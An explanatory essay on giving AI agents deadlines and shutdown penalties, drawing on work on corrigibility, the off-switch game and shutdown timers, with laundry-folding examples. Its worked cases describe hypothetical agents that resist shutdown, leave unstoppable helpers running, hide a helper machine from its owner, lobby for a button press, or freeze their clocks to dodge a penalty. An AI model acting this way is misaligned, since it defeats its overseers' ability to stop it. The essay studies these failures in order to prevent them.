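# Time-limited objectives: specifying a utility function that makes an AI stop after a deadline

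## What it means to give an objective a deadline

A time-limited objective is a goal that covers only a set period of time. An AI agent, a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal, works until the deadline and then halts, along with any program or machine it started. An ordinary machine does not interfere with its timer, but an agent that can plan around its own off-switch might, because most goals give it some reason to keep running. AI safety researchers have therefore tried to write the time limit into the goal itself, so that an agent pursuing the goal as well as it can will also stop. Much of their vocabulary comes from real-time computing and from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward.

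Suppose an agent has ten minutes to fold laundry, divided into 600 steps of one second each. A shirt takes 15 steps, so the agent can fold 40 shirts if nothing goes wrong. Its owner wants it to do the folding and to be off after step 600. She also wants any helpers it started to stop by then, such as a second folding machine it switched on to save time, a script that orders baskets, or a copy of its own program on another computer. Of these requirements, designers most easily forget the one about helpers.

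A utility function assigns a number to each possible course of events. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define it over whole histories of the world rather than single moments. This suits objectives with deadlines, because "off from step 601 onwards" describes a history. For example, a utility function could give one point for each shirt folded by step 600.

Expected utility is the average utility of a plan, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose the agent can use a faster fold that finishes 60 shirts but jams one time in four, finishing none. It is worth 45 on average and the steady fold 40, so an agent that maximizes expected utility chooses the faster fold. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in every situation it might meet, including situations that never come up.

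### Why most goals are a reason to stay on

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, summarized the problem with a line about a robot, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In an online exchange with other researchers, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he described an agent whose only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A person in its world has some chance, however small, of switching it off first, and the agent has a button that switches off the person. The best plan for fetching the coffee then includes pressing that button, although nobody gave the agent any fear of death or wish for power.

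*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) compares a robot that acts at once, bypassing human oversight, with one that first waits for a person's verdict. Suppose the robot is certain that its action is worth some positive amount U, and treats the verdict as a random event that lets it proceed with probability p. Waiting is then worth pU, and bypassing is worth U. If U is 40 shirts and p is 95 per cent, waiting is worth 38 shirts and bypassing is worth 40. The result changes when the robot is unsure what its action is worth to the person and expects her to judge well, because her reaching for the switch is then evidence that the action is bad. This remedy relies on the robot's uncertainty about the goal and doesn't require a deadline.

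People dispute how widely the argument applies. Its general form is the instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in 2012. The thesis holds that some means, such as staying in operation, would help with a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad challenges the appeal to this thesis in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, noting that it infers what agents are likely to pursue from what would help them. The fact that something would help an agent does not by itself give us reason to expect the agent to pursue it. Tony Zador, a neuroscientist in the same exchange as Russell, objected that attacking people is risky for a robot and so is seldom its best plan. Russell correctly replied that attacking is the best plan in the decision problem he had defined, but this leaves open how often real situations resemble that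 problem. Resistance can also take milder forms than attack, such as the promises, threats and copies on new servers mentioned in *The shutdown problem*.

The reply most relevant to deadlines came from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook. He wrote that once the robot has delivered the coffee, its motive for self-preservation disappears and you can turn it off. This seems right if the goal really ends at delivery, and every time-limited objective relies on the same idea. It doesn't address Russell's example, where the threat comes before delivery. Also, losing its reason to stay on doesn't give an agent a reason to switch off.

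### A deadline as a constraint on utility

Russell and Subramanian place a deadline mainly in the utility function, rather than in an event in the world like a bell that rings at step 600. They argue for this by comparing a deadline with its opposite, the starter's pistol. Both can be the same noise at a known time. They differ in what acting before or after the noise is worth, since a runner gets nothing for moving before the pistol or after the deadline.

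Their formal definition applies to tasks that come in episodes, each of which ends with a particular kind of action. Their own example is a machine that reads the address on a letter and ends the episode by dropping the letter into a bin. For the laundry, the ending action could be handing over the folded pile. Write t_d for the deadline. A task has a fixed deadline at t_d if two conditions hold, given here in slightly simplified notation:

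- U(ending action a at t) = U(waiting, then the same a at t_d), for every t ≤ t_d.
- If U(course 1 up to t_d) ≤ U(course 2 up to t_d), then U(course 1 up to t) ≤ U(course 2 up to t), for every t ≥ t_d.

Under the condition on early action, the same pile earns the same utility at step 200 as at step 600, so the agent gets no bonus for speed and may use all the time it has. The condition on late action fixes the ranking of any two courses of action at the deadline, including ties. If two courses agree in every detail up to step 600, they are tied at that point and stay tied, even if the agent then sits still in one and floods the laundry room in the other. Russell and Subramanian describe this as actions after the deadline having no effect on utility.

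An agent that knows its deadline can plan to fit it. Russell and Subramanian show that if the agent has several decision procedures, each with a running time and a quality, the best program is the single highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. They illustrate the harder case, in which the deadline may fall at any moment, with three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere in the next ten seconds, running them in that order gives an expected quality of 0.25. An agent that knew it had the full ten seconds could run the slowest procedure alone and get 0.7.

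Neither condition requires the agent to be off. At step 601, staying on and switching off have equal utility, as do all other actions, and the failure to stop helpers starts from this indifference. Papers that use such objectives for other purposes tend to assume that the agent switches off. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), for instance, the agent adds up utility over a fixed lifetime, and nothing that happens afterward counts. The paper mentions the agent's actual end only in a parenthesis, which says "presumably the agent is then retired".

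### Fixed deadline, moving horizon, discounting

Two other ways of limiting an agent's concern for the future look like deadlines and are not. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, put all of them into one framework. At each step k the agent plans ahead by adding up the rewards it expects, after multiplying the reward at each later step t by a weight. The limits differ only in the weights. Set to ten minutes, they look like this:

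| Rule | Weight at step k on a reward at step t | What counts at step 1 | What counts at step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | 1 if t ≤ 600, otherwise 0 | Steps 1 to 600 | Step 600 |
| Moving horizon | 1 if t − k < 600, otherwise 0 | Steps 1 to 600 | Steps 600 to 1,199 |
| Geometric discounting | γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1 | Every step, later ones less | Every step from 600 on, later ones less |

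A fixed deadline and a moving horizon are indistinguishable at step 1, but an agent with a moving horizon always has ten minutes ahead of it. At step 600 it has as much to gain from staying on as it had at the start, so it never stops. Chess programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead also use a moving horizon, usually without harm, because the game ends by itself.

Discounting is easier to mistake for a time limit, because a strong discount makes an agent short-sighted. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, measures this effect by an effective horizon, the number of steps that carry half of the total weight. For γ = 0.95, his formula gives about 14 steps. A designer could extend the horizon to 600 steps by choosing γ of about 0.99885, but half of the total weight would then lie beyond the ten minutes. At step 600, half of the remaining weight would lie beyond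 about step 1,200. The weights shrink but never reach zero, so the agent always gives some weight to later steps.

Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which these differences determine what the agent does. An agent can collect a prize only once, and the prize grows while it waits. It is worth 1/2 immediately, 2/3 after one step, 3/4 after two, and so on towards 1. An agent with a moving horizon of two steps compares 1/2 now with 2/3 next, and waits. It then compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again, and continues this way forever without collecting anything. A discounting agent with γ = 0.9 values the successive options at 0.5, 0.6, about 0.61 and about 0.58, so it waits two steps and takes the 3/4. An agent with a fixed deadline collects at the last step that counts, as Hutter shows for a nearly identical prize.

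The moving-horizon agent is time-inconsistent, meaning that it makes a plan and then drops it without learning anything new. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent avoids this in every environment exactly when the weights it uses later are a constant multiple of the weights it used at the start. A fixed deadline meets this condition because its weights never change, and geometric discounting meets it too. The moving horizon violates it at the second step, when the weight on step 601 rises from 0 to 1. For the laundry agent, consistency means that whatever it plans at step 1 to do at step 599 is still its best choice at step 599.

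### Timers and buttons

A timer goes off at a moment fixed in advance, whereas people can press a shutdown button whenever they like, and whether they do depends partly on how the agent behaves. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) formalizes the button problem. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have one utility function for normal work and another that rewards shutting down, and they want to combine them into a single function that meets five conditions. The agent must have an incentive to shut down if the button is pressed, no incentive to prevent the press, and no incentive to cause it. It must build helpers and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it should do its normal work as well as it can. The obvious combination is for the agent to follow whichever function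 the button selects, but this fails if the reward for shutting down is the wrong size. If the reward is too low, the agent will give up some utility to keep people away from the button. If it is too high, the agent will do the same to get them to press it, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. Soares and colleagues also tried a correction that makes the two cases equal in expected utility. This removes both incentives in their simple form, but the agent won't give up even a little utility to make its helpers obey the button, and it can still be rewarded for rigging the button to go off after bad news. They knew of no function that met all five conditions.

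The designs in the following sections all start from the easier case in which someone can name the stopping time, or at least a price or a rule for it, before the agent starts. There are five of them:

- A shutdown timer scores the folding up to step 600 and then subtracts a penalty larger than anything the agent could have earned if it is not off.
- Limiting effort as well as time means giving the agent a modest target, a certain number of folded shirts, and bounding what it spends on reaching that target.
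- Charging for time takes a fixed amount off the agent's utility for every second it runs, much as a waiting taxi runs up a fare.
- Making shutdown the goal gives the agent a single final aim, being off, and leaves its owner to arrange that folding the laundry is the way to get there.
- An agent with no preference about when it stops ranks outcomes only against others in which it runs for the same length of time, so that it never prefers a longer run to a shorter one or the reverse.

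## Why scoring only the deadline leaves helpers running

Because a fixed deadline leaves the laundry agent indifferent at step 601, the agent has no reason to switch off the second folding machine, the basket script or any copy of itself that it started along the way. How much this matters depends on what exactly the designer wrote. Here are three versions, each plausible as a first attempt:

- Formula A: U = 1 if the laundry is folded at step 600, and 0 otherwise.
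- Formula B: U = 1 if the laundry is folded at step 600 and the main program is off from step 601 onwards, and 0 otherwise.
- Formula C: U = the number of shirts folded, however late, if the main program is off from step 601 onwards, and 0 otherwise.

The main program is the one the owner started. Formulas A and B are indicator utilities, which equal 1 if a stated condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, so a plan's expected utility is the probability that it meets the condition. The numbers in the laundry example are made up for illustration.

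### Folded at the deadline

Suppose the agent can hand the job to either of two folding machines. One has a stop routine, which reads the clock every second and cuts the machine's power at step 600. Reading the clock takes a little time, and the routine occasionally halts the machine early by mistake, so this machine finishes the pile with probability 0.990. The other machine has no stop routine and finishes with probability 0.991. Under formula A these probabilities are the expected utilities, so the agent picks the machine that won't stop.

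The machine without a stop routine does better in only one run in a thousand, but the utility function counts nothing that would offset this advantage. Even if that machine had a 50% chance of overheating later that night and burning down the house, its expected utility would still be 0.991, because the fire would come after step 600. Improving the stop routine helps only if the routine no longer lowers expected utility at all, and even then the two machines tie. A program has to break ties somehow, perhaps by taking the first option on a list, so a detail that nobody thought about would decide whether the machine ever stops.

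Once the deadline has passed, the main program also gains nothing by either running or halting. It may well still halt, for instance because its plan has run out of steps, but then the owner is relying on the code around the utility function rather than on the function itself. The agent is exactly indifferent only if it is certain that step 600 has passed. If it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its clock runs fast, the laundry may still be due, so guarding the pile for a while longer raises its expected utility slightly, and it has no reason to stop.

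The same problem arises when the helper is more complex than a simple machine. An agent with a deadline may build a successor without one, because the deadline limits which results the agent counts but not what it can build to get them. If a program that pursues folded laundry for ever is slightly more likely to have this pile ready in ten minutes, formula A makes it the better successor.

### Folded, and the main program off

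Formula B gives the agent a strong reason to halt its main program, because staying on is now worth 0 and halting is worth the probability that the laundry is folded. The agent can halt equally well whichever machine it used, so the comparison between the machines is still 0.990 against 0.991, and it again starts the one without a stop routine. It waits for the pile, switches itself off on time and earns full utility, while the machine keeps running.

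The resulting harm doesn't require a motive. A basket script that places one order a minute will place 1,440 more in the day after the deadline. The main program could cancel the script in its last second, but formula B gives cancelling no value, so the program will prefer any other use of that second that makes the pile even slightly more likely to be ready. A helper may even have the job of keeping the main program off after the deadline, which is a problem for designs that limit effort as well as time.

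Formula B could easily pass a test on an agent that can't start other programs, because the whole system would stop at step 601 every time. The fault appears only when the agent can delegate, and a more capable agent will usually have more ways to delegate.

### Work without end, and the main program off

Under formula C, the agent has a positive reason to leave a helper running. A folding machine that finishes a shirt every ten seconds folds 60 by the deadline. It folds 8,640 more in the next day, provided that the formula counts a shirt again each time the machine refolds it. A machine with a stop routine is therefore worth 60, while one without is worth 8,700 after a day and more after that. If the agent does all the folding itself, it gets 40, and staying on past the deadline to fold more would reduce its utility to 0. Its best plan is to create a helper that will outlast it and then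 turn itself off.

This plan satisfies the shutdown condition completely. It also makes the agent willing to accept large risks and costs for the helper's sake:

- A machine without a stop routine that has a 1 per cent chance of working for the whole period, and otherwise folds nothing, is worth 87 shirts. The agent prefers it to a machine that is certain to fold 60 and stop.
- If the agent spends all ten minutes building the machine and has nothing folded at step 600, it is still 8,580 shirts ahead a day later. The owner doesn't even get her laundry on time.
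- If the owner notices the machine an hour after the deadline and unplugs it, the total is 420. Hiding it from her for the full day is worth another 8,280.

Hiding the machine follows from Russell's coffee argument, applied to the helper instead of the robot. The shutdown condition removes the reason to keep the main program running, but the same reason now applies to whatever the main program leaves behind.

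Nobody would choose formula C for laundry, but it is easier to write by accident when the work has a running total, such as a bank balance or the number of parts a factory has made. The designer adds a condition about the machine but doesn't specify when the total stops counting. By Russell and Subramanian's definition, formula C has no fixed deadline, because two courses of action that are tied at step 600 can differ by thousands of shirts a day later. One repair is to count only the shirts folded before the main program halts. This removes the agent's motive for handing the work to a helper, but, as with formula B, the agent still has no reason to stop a helper that is already running.

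### Published versions of the failure

Most of the formal work on this failure concerns shutdown buttons. It also applies to deadlines because a button press, like a deadline, separates a period when work counts from one when everything should stop. Soares and colleagues require an agent to pass its shutdown behaviour on to every new subsystem. They tried making the agent indifferent to the button, but this doesn't meet that requirement. In their example, an agent is about to write the software for the heavy machinery on a building site. It won't give up any working time or computing power to make the machinery halt safely when someone presses the button, however bad the result would be if the machinery kept running after a shutdown.

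The correction causes this. If someone presses the button, the agent receives its utility for shutting down, plus what it would have expected from normal work, minus what it expected from shutting down. Suppose that leaving out the stop routine raises the value of normal work from 100 to 101 and lowers the value of shutdown from 0 to −1,000. With the routine, the agent gets 0 + 100 − 0 = 100. Without it, the agent gets −1,000 + 101 − (−1,000) = 101. The correction cancels the loss of 1,000, so the gain of 1 determines the choice. Under formula A, one run in a thousand similarly determined the choice, because the loss came after the deadline and so didn't count.

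In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) found a similar sensitivity in a system that learns what a person values from her instructions. The system has a 10 per cent chance of starting with a faulty reward function. In certain states of the game it is hard-coded to shut down when told to, and it receives as much reward for shutting down there as it would have expected from carrying on. It can also take a detour that avoids those states. If the detour slightly reduces its reward, the system stays on the main route and the person can stop it. But a faulty system takes the detour if doing so earns even a trivial amount, perhaps because the shutdown button's hardware is useful for something else. The person then loses on average whatever orders she gives, since she loses 50 in one case out of twenty and can never gain more than 2. Carey points out that the detour can equally represent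 the system removing the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown, and concludes that this design fails to preserve shutdown in subagents. Carey chose the small reward, so the example shows that a trivial incentive can be enough to make a system avoid shutdown, but not how often real systems would find one.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates the choice of helper. An all-knowing agent runs a car factory, and after a while people press a button to end the production of petrol cars. A petrol car is worth 2 to the agent before the button press and −2 after. The agent can build a second petrol line, controlled by one of two kinds of sub-agent. One kind stops when the main agent sends a signal, and the other never stops. Both cost the same.

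An agent with no correction chose the stoppable line because it looked ahead to the losses an unstoppable one would cause after the press. But it also used production capacity to lobby people to press the button later. Adding a correction that made the agent indifferent to the press ended both the lobbying and the preference for a stoppable line, so the agent valued the two kinds of sub-agent exactly equally. The agent chose the stoppable line again after a further penalty of 10,000 was added for whenever an agent devoted to the post-press goal would be left able to achieve too little.

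The penalty protects only what the post-press goal measures. Holtman considers a sub-agent that builds petrol engines instead of whole cars. The post-press goal counts finished cars, so a growing stock of engines doesn't lower the agent's score, and none of the simulated agents has any incentive to give the engine line a stop function. Holtman argues this from the definitions and did not simulate it, but the argument seems right. Like the folding machine under formula B, the engine line is outside the condition, so the agent can satisfy the condition and leave the line running. Holtman expects most advanced agents to keep their sub-agents stoppable anyway, to be able to reassign them. He also suggests extra safeguards, including a penalty for sub-agents that can't be stopped, which would require defining "sub-agent" and "stopped".

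### Requiring shutdown to pass to helpers

Soares and colleagues thought it generally unsatisfactory to add the missing requirement through a penalty, such as one for building anything that won't stop. An agent that still has a reason to build unstoppable helpers will search for one that the penalty's definition doesn't cover, and they consider that search dangerous even if the designers expect it to fail. They also asked how much an agent should sacrifice to keep its helpers stoppable. An agent that would sacrifice nothing behaves like the one on the building site. If there is no limit to what it would sacrifice, it might use up valuable resources checking and rechecking that it could still shut down.

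One way to keep an agent from trading its stop routine for task reward is to rank its priorities strictly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) splits the agent's utility into five parts, with deference to people at the top and task reward at the bottom, weighted so that no gain in a lower part can make up for a loss in a higher one. Such an agent would not give up a stop routine to gain one successful run in a thousand, as long as losing the routine counted as a loss in one of the higher parts. The paper claims a guaranteed limit on the probability of a violation, including for agents that create other agents, if the agent has learned each part to within a stated error and plans nearly as well as possible.

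*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) tries to remove the agent's motive to create descendants that people can't correct, and then adds a penalty for creating them. The agent gets the power to refuse changes, including shutdown, for itself and all its descendants. The new goal scores each action as though the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. Since the agent loses nothing by accepting, it has no reason to prefer such descendants. The penalty for creating them is larger than the whole range of utility at stake. Hudson proves that any agents the goal gives a reason to create will also accept changes, as will the agents they have reason to create in turn, and that performance doesn't suffer as long as nobody requests a change.

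The proof assumes that the designer already knows which actions create the wrong kind of agent. Hudson leaves a full definition of those actions to later work and suggests approximating them in the short term as training a neural network on a goal that resists correction. This may be a sensible start for today's AI systems, but it would not cover the laundry agent's folding machine or basket script, because nobody trained either one.

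Some versions of the problem leave out this requirement. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates the problem in terms of requests to shut down in specified circumstances, and treats preserving safety measures as out of scope. This division is reasonable, but an agent could comply with every request addressed to it and still have helpers running elsewhere.

### When the helper has the same deadline

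A copy of an agent with formula A, made to help with a ten-minute job, has no reason to stop at the deadline. At step 601 it is as indifferent to whether it keeps running as the original. Defenders of simple deadlines can reply that a helper that counts only what the main program counts also gains nothing by running past step 600, so it has no reason to hide, resist its owner or gather equipment for later. This is a good reply to the more alarming stories about helpers, although doubt about its clock might still give the copy a reason to keep itself running.

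The reply also assumes that the helper has a goal. A folding machine without a stop routine doesn't count anything, and the script keeps ordering baskets because its code is a loop. Such helpers need a built-in timer or something else to stop them at the deadline. Holtman's stoppable line waits for a signal from the main agent. That works when a button triggers the stop, but with a deadline the main agent may have switched itself off without sending the signal.

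If the helper is a copy of the agent, with formula B copied word for word, whether it halts depends on what "the main program" refers to. If the phrase still refers to the program that the owner started, the copy has a reason to make sure that program halts but no reason to halt itself. If the phrase refers to whichever program is using the formula, the copy also halts on time, but any machine or script it started keeps running.

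The main program also needs a reason to pass its deadline on, and another of Holtman's simulations suggests that it often won't have one. The factory agent could rewrite its own reward function during the run. It was indifferent to raising the reward for an electric car from 1 to 1.5, because a petrol car was worth 2 and it would go on building petrol cars either way. It refused to raise the reward to 2 or more, because its successor might then build electric cars, which scored lower under the original reward function. The agent judged a change of goal only by how the successor's actions would affect the original score. An agent with a deadline would judge a helper's goal in the same way. If two helpers fold equally well until step 600, the agent would be indifferent between them, even if one has a goal that extends past that step.

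The deadline does rule out some ambitious helpers. A helper with goals in the distant future might spend the first nine minutes collecting more machines and fold for only the last minute. At one shirt every ten seconds, it would finish 6 shirts by step 600. Under formula A or B, the agent would reject this helper because the pile wouldn't be ready. But it could still accept a helper whose longer plans don't reduce the number of shirts folded by the deadline. An agent might also choose a copy of itself, which would have the same deadline, but only because a copy is easy to make and predict.

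So the reply holds best when every helper is an agent with the same fixed deadline and a goal that requires the helper itself to be off as well. With formula C, the reply fails even for a perfect copy, because a helper that shares the goal also counts shirts with no time limit. If "the main program" still means the original, the copy gains 8,640 shirts for every day it keeps running.

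## The case for a deadline backed by a large penalty

Formula B gives the laundry agent credit for halting its main program only if the laundry is also folded. If the laundry clearly won't be folded in time, the agent gets 0 whether it halts or not. The agent may also accept a higher risk of failing to halt in exchange for a better chance of finishing the laundry. Suppose a cautious plan always halts on time but finishes the laundry only half the time, while a bolder plan finishes it 90 per cent of the time and, independently, halts on time 60 per cent of the time. The bolder plan has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, against 0.5 for the cautious one, so the agent chooses it despite a 40 per cent chance of running past the deadline. A shutdown timer scores the work and the shutdown separately, and makes the penalty for a failed shutdown larger than the highest possible score for the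 work.

David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes online as davidad, worked out the mathematics of such a timer. He claimed that the idea deserved to be better known, but not that it was new.

### Two objectives in sequence

Most models in reinforcement learning use the same reward rule at every moment. Dalrymple lets the rule depend on the clock. A time-bounded objective is then a pair (τ, R), where τ is a number of steps and R gives the reward at each of them. Two such objectives join into one:

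- (τ₁, R₁) followed by (τ₂, R₂) lasts τ₁ + τ₂ steps.
- R₁ sets the reward for the first τ₁ steps, and R₂ sets it for the remaining τ₂.

The agent's utility is the sum of all these rewards, and nothing after the last step counts.

In a shutdown timer, R₁ is the task. Its reward at each step lies between r_min and r_max, so the best and worst possible totals differ by D = τ₁ × (r_max − r_min). R₂ is the shutdown check. At each step of the check, the agent gets 0 if it is off and −C × D if it isn't, where the designer chooses C > 1. The check can be as short as one step.

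In the laundry example, suppose the agent can earn between 0 and 1 at each of 600 steps, and C is 100. Then D is 600, and the penalty for being on at step 601 is 60,000. The designer can set this penalty without understanding everything the task reward encourages, because the formula uses only the reward's bounds.

### Why the agent is almost certainly off

Dalrymple's proof assumes that at least one policy shuts the agent down in time for certain. It then shows that an optimal agent, one whose expected utility is as high as possible, is off with probability at least 1 − 1/C. He argues by contradiction, but the same inequalities also work directly:

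1. The policy that shuts down for certain never pays the penalty. Even if it does the task as badly as possible, it is worth at least τ₁ × r_min.
2. Let p be the probability that the optimal policy is off at the check. Even if this policy does the task perfectly, it is worth at most τ₁ × r_max − (1 − p) × C × D.
3. The optimal policy is worth at least as much as any other, so τ₁ × r_max − (1 − p) × C × D ≥ τ₁ × r_min.
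4. Moving the task rewards to one side gives (1 − p) × C × D ≤ D, and therefore 1 − p ≤ 1/C.

With C = 100, the laundry agent is off with probability at least 0.99. A policy that stayed on in 2 per cent of runs would incur an average penalty of 1,200 and could gain at most 600 from folding, so it would do better to switch off at step 1 and fold nothing.

The agent would come near the 1 per cent limit only if the extra risk made the difference between no reward and a perfect score. A smaller gain justifies a smaller risk. To gain one more shirt worth 15, for 15 steps of folding, the agent will accept at most an additional 1 in 4,000 chance of missing the deadline.

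Real switches sometimes jam, so perhaps no policy shuts down for certain. Dalrymple thought his assumption was not badly inaccurate, and his proof doesn't cover the case where it fails. The same steps give a weaker guarantee, which is an extension of his result and not part of it. Let q be the highest shutdown probability that any policy can reach. The policy that reaches it is worth at least τ₁ × r_min − (1 − q) × C × D. Replacing the right-hand side of step 3 with this amount gives

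1 − p ≤ (1 − q) + 1/C.

If the best attainable probability of being off is 0.995, the laundry agent stays on in at most 1.5 per cent of runs. Raising C to 10,000 lowers this limit to 0.51 per cent. But the penalty is then 6 million, so a one-in-10,000 chance of avoiding it is worth as much as the whole task. A very large C therefore gives the agent a reason to make great efforts to remove any doubt about whether it is off.

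### Working backwards from the last step

Because the objective has a last step, the agent can compute its policy by starting there and working backwards. Write Q(t, s, a) for the total reward it expects from step t onwards if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The finite-horizon Bellman equation is

Q(t, s, a) = R(t)(s, a) + E[max over a′ of Q(t + 1, s′, a′)],

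where s′ is the next situation, a′ is the next action, and E takes the average over the situations that might follow. Beyond the last step, Q is 0. In the more common infinite-horizon version, Q doesn't depend on t, and a discount factor shrinks the value of the future. That version has no last step to start from.

Suppose that folding earns 1 per step, and that the agent's switch takes one step to use and works 99 times in 100. The agent can try again if it fails. The calculation then runs backwards like this:

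| Step | Expected reward from here if the agent folds now | Expected reward from here if it tries the switch now |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | −59,999 | −600 |
| 599 | −599 | −6 |
| 598 | −5 | −0.06 |
| 597 | 0.94 | −0.0006 |

If the agent waits until step 600, it has one try at switching off, which leaves a 1 per cent chance of losing 60,000, an average loss of 600. Starting at step 599 gives it two tries, and starting at step 598 gives it three. Folding is the better choice up to step 597, so the agent begins switching off at step 598. It then misses the deadline in one run in a million, well inside the guaranteed limit, and gives up three steps of work for the extra safety.

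Dalrymple suggests adapting existing learning algorithms by giving them the current time as an input to Q. For a robot with cameras and many possible movements, such an algorithm would only approximate the solution, and training might produce a system whose goal differs from the one in the formula.

### Why the agent keeps its goal and its clock

Dalrymple argues that an agent with a deadline has no motive to edit the deadline out, because the timer's utility is consistent over time. The utility of a course of events equals the utility of its first part plus the utility of the rest, with the rest scored from the clock time at which it begins. A plan for steps 400 to 601 therefore has the same value when the agent reaches step 400 as it had at step 1.

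The timer meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition for consistency because its weights on future rewards never change. They also prove that small changes in such weights, for instance from rounding errors, can cause only a limited loss if rewards lie between 0 and 1. This result is less reassuring about the timer, because an error in the weight on the penalty causes 60,000 times as much loss as the same error in the weight on one step of folding. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* also combines a fixed lifetime with backward calculation to keep an agent's plans consistent.

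Suppose that at step 500 the agent could delete the penalty from its own program. Its edited self would keep folding past the deadline. But the agent judges the edit by its present utility function, which still includes the penalty, so the edit gains three steps of folding and loses 60,000. Setting its clock back a minute would also score badly, because the agent would then miss the real deadline.

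The argument about the clock assumes that the agent's utility depends on the real time. If a program instead computes the reward from a clock reading, and the agent tries to maximize the program's output, the agent could freeze the clock at step 599 and never receive the penalty. Dalrymple's argument covers an agent that judges future events by its current utility function, and a designer would still have to build such an agent.

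The timer also changes the effect of doubt about the time. Under formula A, an agent that suspected its clock was fast had a reason to keep guarding the pile, whereas under the timer, an agent that suspects its clock is slow has a reason to stop early. Suppose the clock shows step 570, the switch is reliable, and the agent gives a 0.1 per cent chance that the check will come at the next step. Continuing to fold carries an expected penalty of 60, and the agent can gain at most 30 more, so it switches off. The owner gets fewer shirts, but stopping early is the safer error. However, if the agent becomes convinced that the check has already passed, it no longer has any reason to switch off.

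### Why a timer is easier than a button

The correction that Soares and colleagues tried removed the agent's motives to influence a button press, but left it unwilling to give up anything to preserve its ability to be shut down. *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk by the director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why with the enchanted broom from *Fantasia*, which has to fill a cauldron unless someone presses its suspend button. With the correction, the broom acts exactly as if the probability of a press were zero. It won't tamper with the button, but it will readily approve an update that deletes the button's code as useless.

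With a timer, the operator can no longer choose when to stop the agent, which makes the problem much easier. Dalrymple explains that the agent's goal changes at step 601 whatever it does, so there is no event for it to manipulate. The agent therefore needs no correction to make it indifferent, and the penalty stays at full strength. This gives the agent a strong reason, which the corrected broom lacks, to keep its own switch working.

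*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls an event unriggable if its probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows. The paper doesn't discuss deadlines, but the arrival of step 601 fits the definition because its probability is always 1. A designer can attach different rewards to unriggable events without giving the agent a motive to interfere with them.

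Their example of a riggable event is getting a wristband at a concert. A robot decides who gets a band reading "18 and over", and later serves drinks at the bar. Half of the people who come are old enough and half are too young, and two thirds of each group look their age. The robot loses 1 point if it asks for identification. A human checks one person in a hundred, and the robot also loses 1 point if the human finds that it made a mistake. At the bar it gains 1 point for serving someone with a band and loses 1 for serving someone without one. Giving bands only to people who look old enough earns the robot about 0.50 points per person on average. It gives them to everyone instead, because that earns 0.99.

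Armstrong and O'Rourke describe how to repair such a reward by replacing the riggable event with an unriggable one. For example, the drinks reward can apply only to people a human happened to check, since the robot can't influence whom the human picks. It can also depend on whether a person would have had a band if the robot had always asked for identification. These repairs need a suitable random check or a sensible default policy, whereas a clock already provides an event that the agent can't rig.

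The drawback of this simplicity is that the timer doesn't help the owner stop the agent early. If she tries to unplug it at step 200, the agent may lose almost 400 units of utility that it could still have gained. The penalty gives it no reason to let her, because it expects to be off by step 601 anyway.

### Acting as if the work will continue

When Dalrymple presented the timer, a commenter asked whether it was the same as a technique that Armstrong and O'Rourke call seamless transition. In that technique an agent pursues reward R until some step t and reward R′ afterwards. At the change it receives one extra payment:

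K = V*(R) − V(R′).

V*(R) is the highest total the agent could expect if it pursued R from that point to the end of the run. V(R′) is what it actually expects to get from R′. Before the change, the agent expects to receive both R′ and K. The two terms for R′ cancel and leave V*(R), so the agent acts as if it were going to pursue R throughout. After the change, the agent has already received K, so only R′ can affect its choices.

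Dalrymple replied that the timer solves a different and technically easier problem, because he was not asking the agent to behave as if it had more time than it does. In the laundry example, let R count the shirts folded over the ten minutes and the following day, and let R′ reward being off. The agent can fold 40 shirts by hand in ten minutes, or spend the time building a machine that folds one every ten seconds. The total by the end of the day could reach 8,620 if it folds first and then builds the machine, or 8,640 if it builds first. The seamless-transition agent therefore builds the machine, has nothing folded at the deadline, and then switches to pursuing being off. The timer agent folds by hand, because only shirts finished by the deadline count.

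Dalrymple's reply seems right, and the timer is better for a job that actually ends. Seamless transition suits work that someone else will take over. For example, an agent that runs a factory until the end of the month should still service the machines in its last week, but a plain timer gives it no reason to.

The two designs also differ in how well they survive self-modification. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that their extra reward isn't stable, because an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They propose multiplying V(R′) by slightly less than 1, so that the agent keeps a small stake in what happens after the change. The timer agent has a much larger stake, since it would lose 60,000 by deleting its penalty.

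### How long the check lasts

If the check lasts one step, the guarantee covers only step 601. An agent that is off at step 601 and restarts at step 602 has met the condition. It gains nothing by restarting, but it also has no reason to cancel an alarm that would wake it or to tell a helper not to switch it back on.

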